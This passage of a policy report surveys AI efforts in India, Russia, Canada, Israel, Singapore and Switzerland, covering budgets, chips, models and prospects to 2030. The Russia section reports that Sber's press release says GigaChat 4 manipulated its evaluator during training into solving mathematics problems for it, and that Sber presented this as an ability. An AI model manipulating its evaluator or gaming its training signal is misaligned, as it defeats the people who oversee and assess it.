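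*Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, also finds that India's computing capacity is badly underused. India's large IT companies install other firms' models for clients around the world and prefer global cloud services. Few Indian start-ups train models, and most of the AI products Indians use are foreign and run abroad. A bigger subsidy for chips would do little to change this.

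### One year's budget against one cluster

The mission has spent far less than promised. It spent ₹19 crore ($2 million) in its first financial year. The government cut the second year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and allocated ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Together, the three amounts come to about 18% of the promised five-year total.

The ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27 is about $105 million, slightly over 2% of the price of the hardware for a 100,000-chip cluster. Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* cites an estimate of ₹26,500–39,000 crore for a 100-megawatt site full of Blackwell-class chips, including buildings and power equipment. A 100,000-chip cluster would need at least two such sites, and two would cost five to seven times as much as the whole five-year mission. Building in Mumbai costs a little over half as much per megawatt as in the United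 States, but that saving applies to only about a quarter of the total cost, because servers and networking make up the rest.

### The models shown in New Delhi

The mission received more than 500 proposals and chose twelve teams, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's news service. Several of the teams presented models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and others followed in November.

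| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 105 billion (10 billion active) | Yes |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | February 2026 | 30 billion (1 billion active) | Yes |
| Param2 17B | BharatGen | February 2026 | 17 billion | Yes, according to BharatGen |
| First Gnani model | Gnani.ai | February 2026 | 5 billion | – |
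| EKA-1 | Soket AI | November 2026 | 26 billion | – |
| Dhīr 5B | ZenteiQ | November 2026 | 5 billion | Yes |

Sarvam's May 2025 model was adapted from Mistral Small, as Build Fast with AI points out, but nine months later the company had trained two models from scratch. It trained them on the mission's chips in a data center run by Yotta, a Mumbai company, with technical help from Nvidia.

The training runs were small. Sarvam trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of what BLOOM's training used in 2022. If the larger model was trained on as many tokens, it took about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30% of the figure for DeepSeek V3 and 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

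BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received ₹989 crore (about $104 million), according to Business Today (2026). That is half of the mission's budget for models. BharatGen worked with Nvidia to develop its 17-billion-parameter model, which covers 22 Indian languages.

There is little independent evidence of how good Indian models are, but any that Artificial Analysis had tested by October 2026 scored below Mistral's Large 4. An official quoted in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* said some Indian models had reached 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but cited no test. The 80% figure is hard to believe as a measure of general ability, since it would put India roughly level with Mistral. Sarvam's Kumar more modestly calls the company's updated 105-billion-parameter model "one of the best Flash-Lite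 class models", a reference to Google's cheapest tier of Gemini.

In August, Sarvam planned to release a trillion-parameter model within six months, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). It had raised $234 million in June at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. If it spent all of that on chips, it could buy about 5,000 B200s, which would provide slightly more computing power than Mistral used to train Large 4, but it would have nothing left for salaries or experiments.

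In November Sarvam began selling access to open-weight models, including China's DeepSeek and Kimi. CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* describes the criticism that followed. Kumar replied that the service runs on chips Sarvam bought privately and that the company is still developing its own models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, also defended Sarvam, saying that AI firms need revenue. That seems right, since AI21 and Aleph Alpha failed largely for lack of it. But if Indian customers prefer Kimi to Sarvam's own models, the new business will fund models that few people choose.

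### Data centers built mostly for foreign companies

According to Mint's *The great compute buildout*, India had nearly 1.8 gigawatts of data centers running in the first half of 2026, most of them for ordinary cloud services. Another 1.3 gigawatts were under construction. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion of investment commitments over the past year. Even at the price per gigawatt of Stargate UAE, which is full of expensive chips, the capacity under construction would account for only $39 billion of that.

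| Project | Announced | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mainly Hyderabad | $17.5 billion | Opened a Hyderabad site in August |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | Under construction |
| Amazon, Mumbai and Hyderabad | $12.7 billion | Expanding existing sites |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 3 gigawatts | First 120 megawatts due by the end of 2026 |
| Adani, several sites | about $100 billion | Mostly plans |
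| Tata Consultancy Services, with OpenAI as customer | 100 megawatts, possibly rising to 1 gigawatt | Agreed in February 2026 |

The first three projects belong to American companies and the other three to Indian ones. Rhodium Group finds that large cloud companies lease about 60% of India's data-center capacity, and that less than 13% is in centers that only Indian organizations use. According to Vietnam Star, Yotta says it owns 60–70% of the country's AI chips and hosted the training of most of the models shown at the summit. Indian developers therefore depend heavily on one company for reliable computing capacity.

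Power is cheap to generate in India but hard to deliver. Between April and June 2026, grid operators wasted 11% of the country's solar output because the lines could not carry it. The lost 8,100 gigawatt-hours could have run four 200-megawatt clusters for a year. AI clusters also need storage or other power stations because they run through the night, when solar plants stop. A typical project needs 30 to 40 separate approvals.

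### Researchers who leave

Many of India's best AI researchers work for American laboratories. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 Google paper, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Two of its eight authors, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, took their first degrees in India and made their careers in the United States. MacroPolo, a Chicago research group, tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019 nearly all those with a first degree from India had gone abroad, and in 2022 about four-fifths had.

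That was an improvement, but foreign companies run the largest laboratories that can draw researchers back to India. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Bengaluru in 2005, and Google opened one there in 2019. Like DeepMind in London, they create skilled jobs without giving the government a model. Both of Sarvam's founders returned after earning doctorates abroad, but years before the mission existed. No prominent Indian researcher seems to have left an American laboratory to start a well-funded one at home, as Yann LeCun did in Paris.

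Funding is one likely reason. Soket raised $27 million in its first large round, 78% of it from the state. Mint contrasts this with Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, which raised $1 billion when it had ten employees. India invested $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in the United States, according to a 2026 Business Today headline. Researchers also have nowhere in India to run experiments on tens of thousands of chips.

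### Why officials prefer small models

Indian officials mostly argue for small models that many people can afford. The government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, has warned about the cost of large models, the resources data centers use and the risk of losing access to foreign chips, according to The Pioneer's *Silicon Valley is spending $700 billion on AI*. Small models are also cheap to run, which matters in a country where OpenAI charges less than $5 a month. ZenteiQ says its models can run offline on a phone.

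Krishnan argues that models built around the structure of Indian languages can be more efficient. A model tuned mainly to English splits many Hindi or Tamil words into more tokens, so the same sentence takes more computing power to process and leaves less room for other text the model can consider at once. A model tuned to Indian languages avoids this, but an American company can tune its models the same way whenever the Indian market is worth the effort.

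Small models also cannot replace the strongest ones in software or cybersecurity, where a cut-off like that of June 2026 would hurt most. Officials may know this, because their aims are inconsistent. Krishnan says Sarvam is working toward a "frontier model, which will come in due course". Rajagopalan writes in *India's AI Wedding Buffet* that the IT ministry wants people to mention India alongside the United States and China within a decade.

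### What would have to change after 2030

India would first have to concentrate its money. At current prices, the mission's whole budget would buy chips equal to more than 50,000 H100s, compared with about 30,000 at Mistral's site near Paris. India has divided that budget among twelve teams, hundreds of smaller projects and several other programs. According to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, more than 200 companies are interested in the mission's next phase, so the government may spread its support even more thinly.

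Larger sums are available. The government has approved about $13 billion for its second semiconductor program, twelve times the mission's budget. Reliance plans to spend ₹10 trillion (about $105 billion) on AI infrastructure over seven years, and about a quarter of that would buy chips to match those an average leading American developer had at the end of 2025. Reliance would have to reserve the chips for an Indian developer and turn away paying tenants, as G42 would have to in Abu Dhabi.

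A developer would also need customers. Officials are considering asking critical government departments to avoid foreign models completely, which would give Indian firms a protected market of the kind that helped DeepSeek and Alibaba. The policy could also leave hospitals and ministries with weaker tools. India's IT companies could be better customers, because they sell to businesses worldwide. One of them, HCLTech, led Sarvam's June funding round.

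Finally, India would need American chips for many years, since the factories it is subsidizing won't make anything comparable soon. Krishnan says Washington sees India as a trusted partner, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure the supply of chips and other AI inputs. But as recently as January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped India's purchases of AI chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May before it took effect. Rhodium Group warns that Chinese developers may want to rent India's idle chips, which would give Washington a reason to tighten the rules again.

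### India's prospects to 2030

India will probably host several gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030, but Indian developers will control only a small part of that computing power. The government has released little of the capital it promised. Reliance and Adani have far more, but they are building data centers to rent out. India has an enormous number of engineers but few people who have trained large models, and many Indians with that experience live in California. Sarvam's best model is well behind Mistral's and probably behind South Korea's too. The United States could stop a national effort by limiting chip sales, but it would lose access to Indian data centers and an important route to foreign customers.

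India is very unlikely to produce a frontier model by 2030, and less likely than Japan because its developers have less money. Over a longer period, India may have more room to improve than any other middle power except perhaps France, because it already has the people and could buy much of what it lacks.

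## Russia: model development under sanctions

Russia's two main developers have more money than their Indian counterparts, who can afford few American chips, but unlike them can't legally buy those chips. Sber, the country's largest bank, makes the GigaChat models. Yandex, the search company that built YaLM 100B, now makes the Alice AI models.

### GigaChat and Alice AI

Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 708 billion parameters, of which it uses about 41 billion for each token. Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens, up from 11 trillion for its predecessor (Antipov 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). At the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that would take 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.5 times the figure for DeepSeek V3 and a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

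| Model | Released | Parameters (active per token) | From scratch? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | by March 2026 | 702 billion (36 billion) | Yes, according to Sber | Yes |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion (28 billion) | Yes, according to Sber | Yes |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion (41 billion) | Yes, according to Sber | Yes |
| Alice AI LLM | October 2025, updated February 2026 | hundreds of billions | No, Yandex started from open weights | No |
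| Alice AI LLM Flash | May 2026 | – | – | No |

GigaChat 4 copies much of DeepSeek's published design. Like DeepSeek V3, it processes each token with 8 of 256 groups of parameters plus one shared group, and it uses DeepSeek's method for handling long texts. South Korea's contest would have allowed this copying. Sber has published versions of the model saved partway through training, which gives outsiders some way to check that it didn't start from another developer's weights.

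Yandex took a cheaper approach. It started Alice AI from open weights and trained the model further on its own data, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*. It had reportedly done the same with Qwen's weights before. Yandex sells access to Alice AI but keeps the weights private.

### Results that outsiders can check

No independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 at launch (Faisal 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). Sber's own results are uneven. The model scored 71% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, about the same as GLM-5.3 and below Mistral's Large 4 at 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it scored 24% against 43% for DeepSeek's V4.1. On DeepSWE, which tests long programming jobs, it scored 35% against 74% for V4.1 Flash. Sber did not compare the model with the strongest Chinese open models, including Kimi K3.

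Its best result, 81% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, means less than it seems to. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Sber's figures for the previous model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, also vary. Sber now reports a score of 65% on the same test, but the model's documentation, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives 43%. The higher figure may come from a separate reasoning version.

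Older GigaChat models have had some outside scrutiny. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the open versions significantly worse than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and called the closed versions' scores dubious (*Import AI 417*). In March 2026 GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranked only 22nd on MERA, a Russian-language leaderboard run by an alliance of Russian companies that includes Sber (MERA, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra*, 2026). Evidence on Yandex's models is thinner. The company's best-known claim, that YandexGPT 5 Pro matched GPT-4o on 64% of tasks, comes from internal tests, according to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*.

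### The lag, according to Russian bankers

In September 2026 Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were "the same half-year" behind American ones, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). He blamed the gap solely on a lack of computing power. He expected it to persist because developers who can run many experiments at once are now winning (Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*).

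Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's generative AI work, gave the same estimates in October. He added that one advantage of following others is that Russian engineers can spend far less on development (Фещук (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*).

The six-month figure fits Sber's own tests. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60 points in July 2026, compared with 61 for a DeepSeek model released seven months earlier. But the scores on academic questions and long programming jobs suggest a wider gap. Sber is therefore probably at least a year behind the American frontier, and eighteen months would not be surprising.

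Kommersant reports that clients of the main Russian cloud services increased their use of foreign models several-fold in 2026, mostly turning to Qwen and DeepSeek. Even Rosneft, an oil company close to the Kremlin, objected to a proposed requirement that only Russian firms develop and train models, using Russian data. It called the requirement technically unworkable, according to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026).

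### How many AI chips Russia has

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. That August, the United States began requiring a licence to export the A100 and the newer H100 to Russia. Reuters reports that Russian companies built their AI supercomputers before the war, on older Nvidia chips (Bryanski, *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*). Yandex's three largest machines had about 3,800 A100s, and Sber's newest had about 800. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 1,400 H100s.

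Sber almost certainly uses newer chips as well. It says it trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in FP8, a compact number format that the A100 doesn't support. The first Nvidia chip to support it was the H100, which went on sale after the sanctions began. The computing power needed to train GigaChat 4 is further evidence. At the speed DeepSeek achieved on V3, GigaChat 4's main training run would have taken about three months on 1,900 H100s. Sber's newest pre-war machine would have needed roughly two years.

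Russia got some of the newer chips through grey imports, bought via intermediaries in third countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia in five months. Each server holds eight H100s or comparable AMD chips, so this route alone may have delivered six times the computing power of the pre-war machines.

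| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Main pre-war machines at Yandex and Sber | about 1,400 |
| Needed to train GigaChat 4 in three months | about 1,900 |
| Servers reportedly shipped from India in 2024 | about 8,900 |
| Government target for 2030 | about 26,000 |

The pre-war machines and the Indian shipment together amount to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Other routes have probably brought in more chips, so a reasonable guess for all of Russia is 20,000, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Twenty thousand would be about 0.1% of the world's stock in January 2026 and two-thirds of what Mistral has near Paris.

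The guess could easily be wrong because Russian companies keep information about their data centers confidential. Imported servers also come without official support, and Kommersant notes that a single fault can mean replacing the whole machine, so some of the imported chips may not be working.

The government's target for computing power is modest. Its AI strategy, revised in 2024, aims to raise Russia's supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. The 2022 figure matches the combined results of Russian machines on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers. Reaching 1 exaflop on that test takes about 26,000 H100s, fewer than Mistral already has.

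### Renting abroad and buying from China

Russian developers already use some foreign computing power. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's head of AI development, said they get around blocks to use it, and called the prospect of a hard border "the severest risk", according to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*. After Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers and supercomputers in 2026, President Putin signed a decree that lets companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree.

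Kazakhstan is the obvious place for Russian developers to look for computing power abroad. Its president told Putin in November that Sber and Yandex were welcome. A month earlier Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, had announced a $2 billion AI center during a visit by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Freedom's first order is for up to 300 servers, or about 5,400 H100-equivalents. Those servers would help Sber, but leasing them to Sber would be reckless because Sber is under American blocking sanctions and Freedom's shares are listed in New York. Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led Pax Silica and a Chinese-led AI organization, and Washington is signaling that Kazakhstan may have to choose between the two sides (RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*).

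China has so far given Russia free models but not chips. Gref went there in May 2026 to ask for the most advanced Chinese processors, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the talks were inconclusive. Huawei can't meet demand at home, and a Chinese supplier would risk American sanctions to serve a small market.

Putin has also promoted joint AI work among the BRICS states, which include Brazil, India, China, South Africa and the UAE. The group can give Russia diplomatic support but little computing power, because few members have chips to spare. The UAE has the most, but the US government decides who may use them.

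### Money, people and the war

Experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4–6 billion roubles, or $50–70 million, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, so it could pay for far larger training runs if it could get the chips. Matching the hardware of an average leading American developer would take about a year and a half of Sber's profits. But the state owns just over half of Sber and needs the dividends to help fund the roughly 13 trillion roubles it planned to spend on defense in 2026. Yandex has less to invest, and one of its managers said Western models receive 20 to 30 times as much investment as Alice AI.

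The war also makes computing more expensive. Ukrainian attacks damaged a data center that Sber was developing, and there are plans for one inside a coal mine far from Ukraine, according to HeadTopics' summary of a New York Times report, *ズベルバンクがAIモデル「GigaChat」最新版発表 戦争の影響下で自国AI依存を推進*. At Sber's November conference, Putin named shortages of electricity, grid capacity and complex components as bottlenecks. His envoy Kirill Dmitriev boasted there that Russia could supply the world's data centers with the cheapest power.

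The digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year. Many kept working remotely for Russian companies. The largest single loss came in 2024, when Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept more than a thousand staff abroad. The parent became Nebius, the cloud company that took on AI21's engineers. Russia still trains excellent mathematicians and programmers, and Sber's recent models show that a capable team stayed.

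The army competes for those people, but it has little need for a frontier model on the battlefield. Drones that find their own targets run small models on cheap computers, and Ukrainian military intelligence has found Nvidia robotics modules in several types of Russian drone. Planning and hacking would benefit more from a stronger model, but the security services can already run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines for both.

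### What Russia could do to a restraint agreement

Russia could refuse inspection. In August 2022, it suspended inspections of its nuclear arsenal under the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. A data center inside a coal mine would also be harder to see from space, although the power lines and cooling needed for frontier training would be hard to hide.

Russia could shelter foreign developers. Dmitriev offered to host data centers for both the United States and China, which is an ordinary commercial offer today. If an agreement capped training elsewhere, a Russian site with cheap power and no inspectors would attract any developer that wanted to evade the cap. That developer would have to bring its own chips, so tracking chip sales would be the main defense against evasion.

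Russia could also buy or copy what it can't build, starting with any open weights published before an agreement took effect. Its intelligence services could try to steal a stronger model's weights.

Finally, Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, at a time when North Korea was supplying it with ammunition. If an AI agreement relied on the council to punish violations, Russia could block the punishment, whether or not it had signed.

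Sber's attitude to safety is another reason for concern. According to its press release, GigaChat 4 manipulated its evaluator during training into solving the mathematics problems for it (Business News This Week's *Sber unveils GigaChat 4*). The release lists this among the model's abilities, but most safety researchers would report it as a fault.

### Out of the race, or a spoiler

The main argument that Russia is out of the race is its shortage of chips. Russia has perhaps 1.5% as much computing power as an average leading American developer had at the end of 2025, and no reliable way to keep up as the leaders' stocks grow. It also depends on Chinese research for its designs. On this view, negotiators could leave Russia out at first and lose little.

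The opposing view is that Russia's weakness makes it more dangerous to an agreement, because it gives up little by staying out and could demand sanctions relief in return for signing. If the leading developers stopped under a freeze, a developer a year behind could also match them in about a year by improving at the leaders' recent pace. Russia would probably take much longer, because it has few chips and would have fewer new methods to copy.

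But a freeze would suit Russia too. It falls further behind every year, and a cap on the leaders is the easiest way to stop that. The government therefore has a reason to sign, provided that inspectors stay away from military sites. Russia looks more likely to bargain hard and cheat in small ways than to race alone. It would become a serious threat if China or a large smuggler supplied it with chips, so China's conduct matters more than whether Russia signs.

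### Russia's prospects to 2030

Russia probably has 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, and its official target for 2030 is no higher. Sber could pay for larger training runs, but the war takes most of the state's spare money. Russia still has good engineers, though many of the best have left. GigaChat 4 may be close to Mistral's Large 4, but only Sber's own tests support that. The United States has already done most of what it can to stop a Russian effort, and China could weaken that effort further by keeping its best models closed.

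Russia is very unlikely to have a frontier model by 2030. Even if a peace settlement in Ukraine ended the sanctions, Sber would start years behind in buying chips, and catching up with Mistral would be a good result.

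## Canada, Israel and other small states with strong researchers

Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland can buy American chips and have unusually many AI researchers for their size. They don't have the Gulf states' money, or control over chipmaking like Taiwan's or the Netherlands'. To reach the frontier, they would need exceptional researchers to make up for small budgets.

### Canada's research schools

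Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal kept working on neural networks when most of the field had lost interest in them. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that beat its rivals by a wide margin. Its success led other researchers to train large networks on Nvidia's chips. Google bought the three men's company the following year. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, and Jimmy Ba, another of Hinton's students, co-founded xAI.

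Element AI, which Bengio co-founded in Montreal in 2016, was an attempt to keep an AI company in Canada. It raised about $250 million, but ServiceNow, an American software company, bought it in 2020 for a reported $230 million.

Cohere, which Aidan Gomez co-founded in Toronto in 2019, has stayed in Canada. Gomez, its chief executive, helped to write the 2017 transformer paper as an intern at Google. In 2025 the company hired Joëlle Pineau, a Montreal professor who had led Meta's main AI research laboratory. Still, one company is little compared with what the two universities contributed.

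### Cohere's funding and models

In October 2026 Cohere announced a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars (about $5 billion), at a valuation of 35.7 billion (about $26 billion). The Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, is leading the round, and Nvidia and a fund owned by Saudi Aramco are also investing. Cohere has secured most of the money, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*, but the German article *Cohere* (2026) notes that the company hasn't disclosed how much it has received.

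The Canadian government is investing 1.6 billion Canadian dollars, which would give it about 4.5% of the company at that valuation. It will pay in stages as Cohere meets targets. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that jobs and revenue targets are "key", and mentioned no target for model quality. In return, Cohere will stay based in Canada and spend 1.7 billion Canadian dollars on computing there by 2030. If all of that went on Nvidia B200s at current prices, it would buy about 25,000 to 30,000 chips, or roughly 5% of the computing power that an average leading American developer may have had at the end of 2025.

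Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha will give it more than 1,000 staff and a second headquarters in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. Aleph Alpha brings contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state government of Baden-Württemberg. The Decoder reports that the German government plans to be an anchor customer and to favor "sovereign" AI in public purchasing. Cohere (2026) says it has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that its annualized revenue grew 165% over the same period.

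Cohere's models are less impressive than its fundraising. The company designs them for office work on few chips. Cohere said that Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model released in March 2025, could run on two chips of the H100's generation. Every Cohere model that Artificial Analysis had tested by October 2026 ranked below Mistral's Large 4, yet investors value Cohere slightly more highly than Mistral. Gomez says Cohere intends to compete at the technological frontier, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere*. But even the whole funding round would buy only one cluster of about 100,000 chips, leaving nothing for staff.

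### Canada's computing program

Canada announced its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in 2024, worth 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years. It set aside up to 700 million for private data centers, up to 1 billion for public supercomputers and up to 300 million to help smaller companies rent chips. The total would buy about a third of a 100,000-chip cluster. Cohere won up to 240 million for a data center in Ontario, planned with the American cloud company CoreWeave.

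Private plans are larger. Bell, a telecoms company that is also investing in Cohere, has announced up to 500 megawatts of AI data centers in British Columbia. In Alberta, the investor Kevin O'Leary has proposed a 7.5-gigawatt campus that would generate most of its own power from gas. Alberta's grid operator has capped supply to large new data centers at 1,200 megawatts through 2028, so projects on that scale can't get all their power from the grid. Canada's plentiful hydroelectric power, gas and cold weather make it an attractive place to build data centers, but American companies are the most likely tenants.

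Canada also has little to bargain with if Washington withholds chips or models. Liu and Turobov find that Canadian firms are spread fairly evenly across the AI supply chain, and none makes anything as hard to replace as Korean memory or Japanese photoresist.

Canada is very unlikely to control a frontier model by 2030. Cohere has a good chance of surviving as a seller of AI models to businesses, and it could catch up with Mistral if it spends most of its new money on training.

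### Israel's developers, supercomputer and army

Buyers valued AI21's engineers more than its models. In December 2025 Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy the company for $2–3 billion, or $10–15 million per employee, mainly to get its staff of roughly 200. No sale followed, and many of the engineers went to Nebius. AI21 is now down to about 70 people.

Nvidia employs thousands of people in Israel. In 2020 it bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment links chips into clusters, for about $7 billion. Large training runs depend on such equipment, so Israeli engineers are helping to develop frontier AI, but for an American company.

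Israel's national supercomputer is small. The plan was for about 4,000 Nvidia B200s, or some 9,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Mistral has near Paris. The government chose Nebius to build and run it, with a grant that covers about a third of the roughly $140 million cost. Nebius rents out part of the machine commercially, so only the rest is available to Israeli researchers and start-ups at a discount.

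The army is the most likely buyer of an Israeli model. In 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Arabic calls and messages, with help from reservists who worked for American technology companies. That September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. That loss gives the army a strong reason to want its own models. But Unit 8200 mostly needs a system that understands spoken Arabic dialects, and it can build that from open weights without a frontier model.

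### Safe Superintelligence, a contender that publishes nothing

Sutskever helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and within weeks co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Tel Aviv. The company says its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. It doesn't plan to sell anything before it has built one.

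SSI has raised a great deal of money for a company without sales. It had raised over $3 billion by July 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *NVIDIA инвестирует миллиарды в ИИ-стартап Ильи Слуцкевера Safe Superintelligence* (2026), and Nvidia then reportedly added $5 billion. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's total of $8 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion and a valuation of $32 billion. Either total is more than Cohere's new round would bring in.

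The Nvidia deal will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's TPUs, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). If SSI spent Nvidia's $5 billion on Rubin chips at the price implied by South Korea's budget, it could buy about 17,000. Their computing power would equal that of about 140,000 H100s, a tenth of what an average leading American developer may have had at the end of 2025.

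Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has released no notable model or research paper, so benchmarks can't be used to compare it with other labs. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that job candidates must leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering SSI's offices. Nvidia says it saw SSI's secret research before investing and found real progress, but Nvidia has a financial interest in SSI as both an investor and a chip supplier.

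Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported investor Gavin Baker's claim that SSI would launch its first model by the end of that month. No launch appears to have followed. Experts quoted by Globes suspect that SSI has found a way for a model to change its own parameters as it reads, so that it keeps learning after training. Today's models forget a document once it leaves the conversation. If the experts are right, SSI might need far fewer chips than its rivals to reach the same level, but nobody outside the company can check. Singh reports that investors put $23 billion into 29 new research laboratories of this kind in two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product.

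SSI's investors, chip orders and founder's record suggest that it deserves to be watched, although a government that relied on published scores would conclude that its offices in Israel and California had nothing at the frontier. Officials would do better to track large chip purchases and ask who will use the chips, because a laboratory can hide its results more easily than a power supply for 17,000 chips.

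Safe Superintelligence would give Israel very little control even if it succeeded. The company calls itself American on its website. It had just over 50 employees in August 2026, only several of them Israeli, according to Globes. An American order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 could bar the Israelis in the Tel Aviv office from using their own company's model.

The Israeli state is very unlikely to control a frontier model by 2030. Israelis could well help build one, but probably for an American company.

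### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore and Switzerland are both rich and have both paid for a national model. Singapore adapted foreign models, while Switzerland trained its own from scratch.

| | SEA-LION (Singapore) | Apertus (Switzerland) |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | AI Singapore, a state-funded program | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center |
| Starting point | Open weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba | Random parameters |
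| Languages | 11 spoken in Southeast Asia | More than 1,000 |
| Training data | Unpublished for the foreign base models | Published, with the code |
| If foreign developers stopped releasing weights | No stronger base for the next version | Little change |

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models itself in 2023, but they had no more than 7 billion parameters. It then adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. The government had announced 70 million Singapore dollars (about $52 million) for the wider program, a small fraction of what Meta or Alibaba spends on a model family. Whenever a better open model appears, AI Singapore can switch to it and improve it for the region, for example in Thai, Burmese or Indonesian. But SEA-LION's general ability comes from the foreign model it starts from, so it can't get ahead of that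 model.

Physical limits also push Singapore toward adaptation. The city has over 1.4 gigawatts of data centers, which use about 7% of its electricity, and it selects new ones partly for their energy efficiency, Khaleej Times reports. The government is putting more effort into users and wants to train 100,000 workers to combine AI with their existing jobs. Singapore isn't trying to build a frontier model and is very unlikely to build one by 2030.

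Switzerland released Apertus, a language model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameter versions, in September 2025. The team trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,800 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, and used up to 4,096 of them for the largest run. They published everything needed to repeat the work. They also excluded websites from the training data if the owners had objected to AI training, even if the objection came after the data was collected.

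The larger version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Apertus used 16 times as much training compute as BLOOM, which is a lot for a public project. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, used about three times as much compute as Apertus, and that xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 80 times as much.

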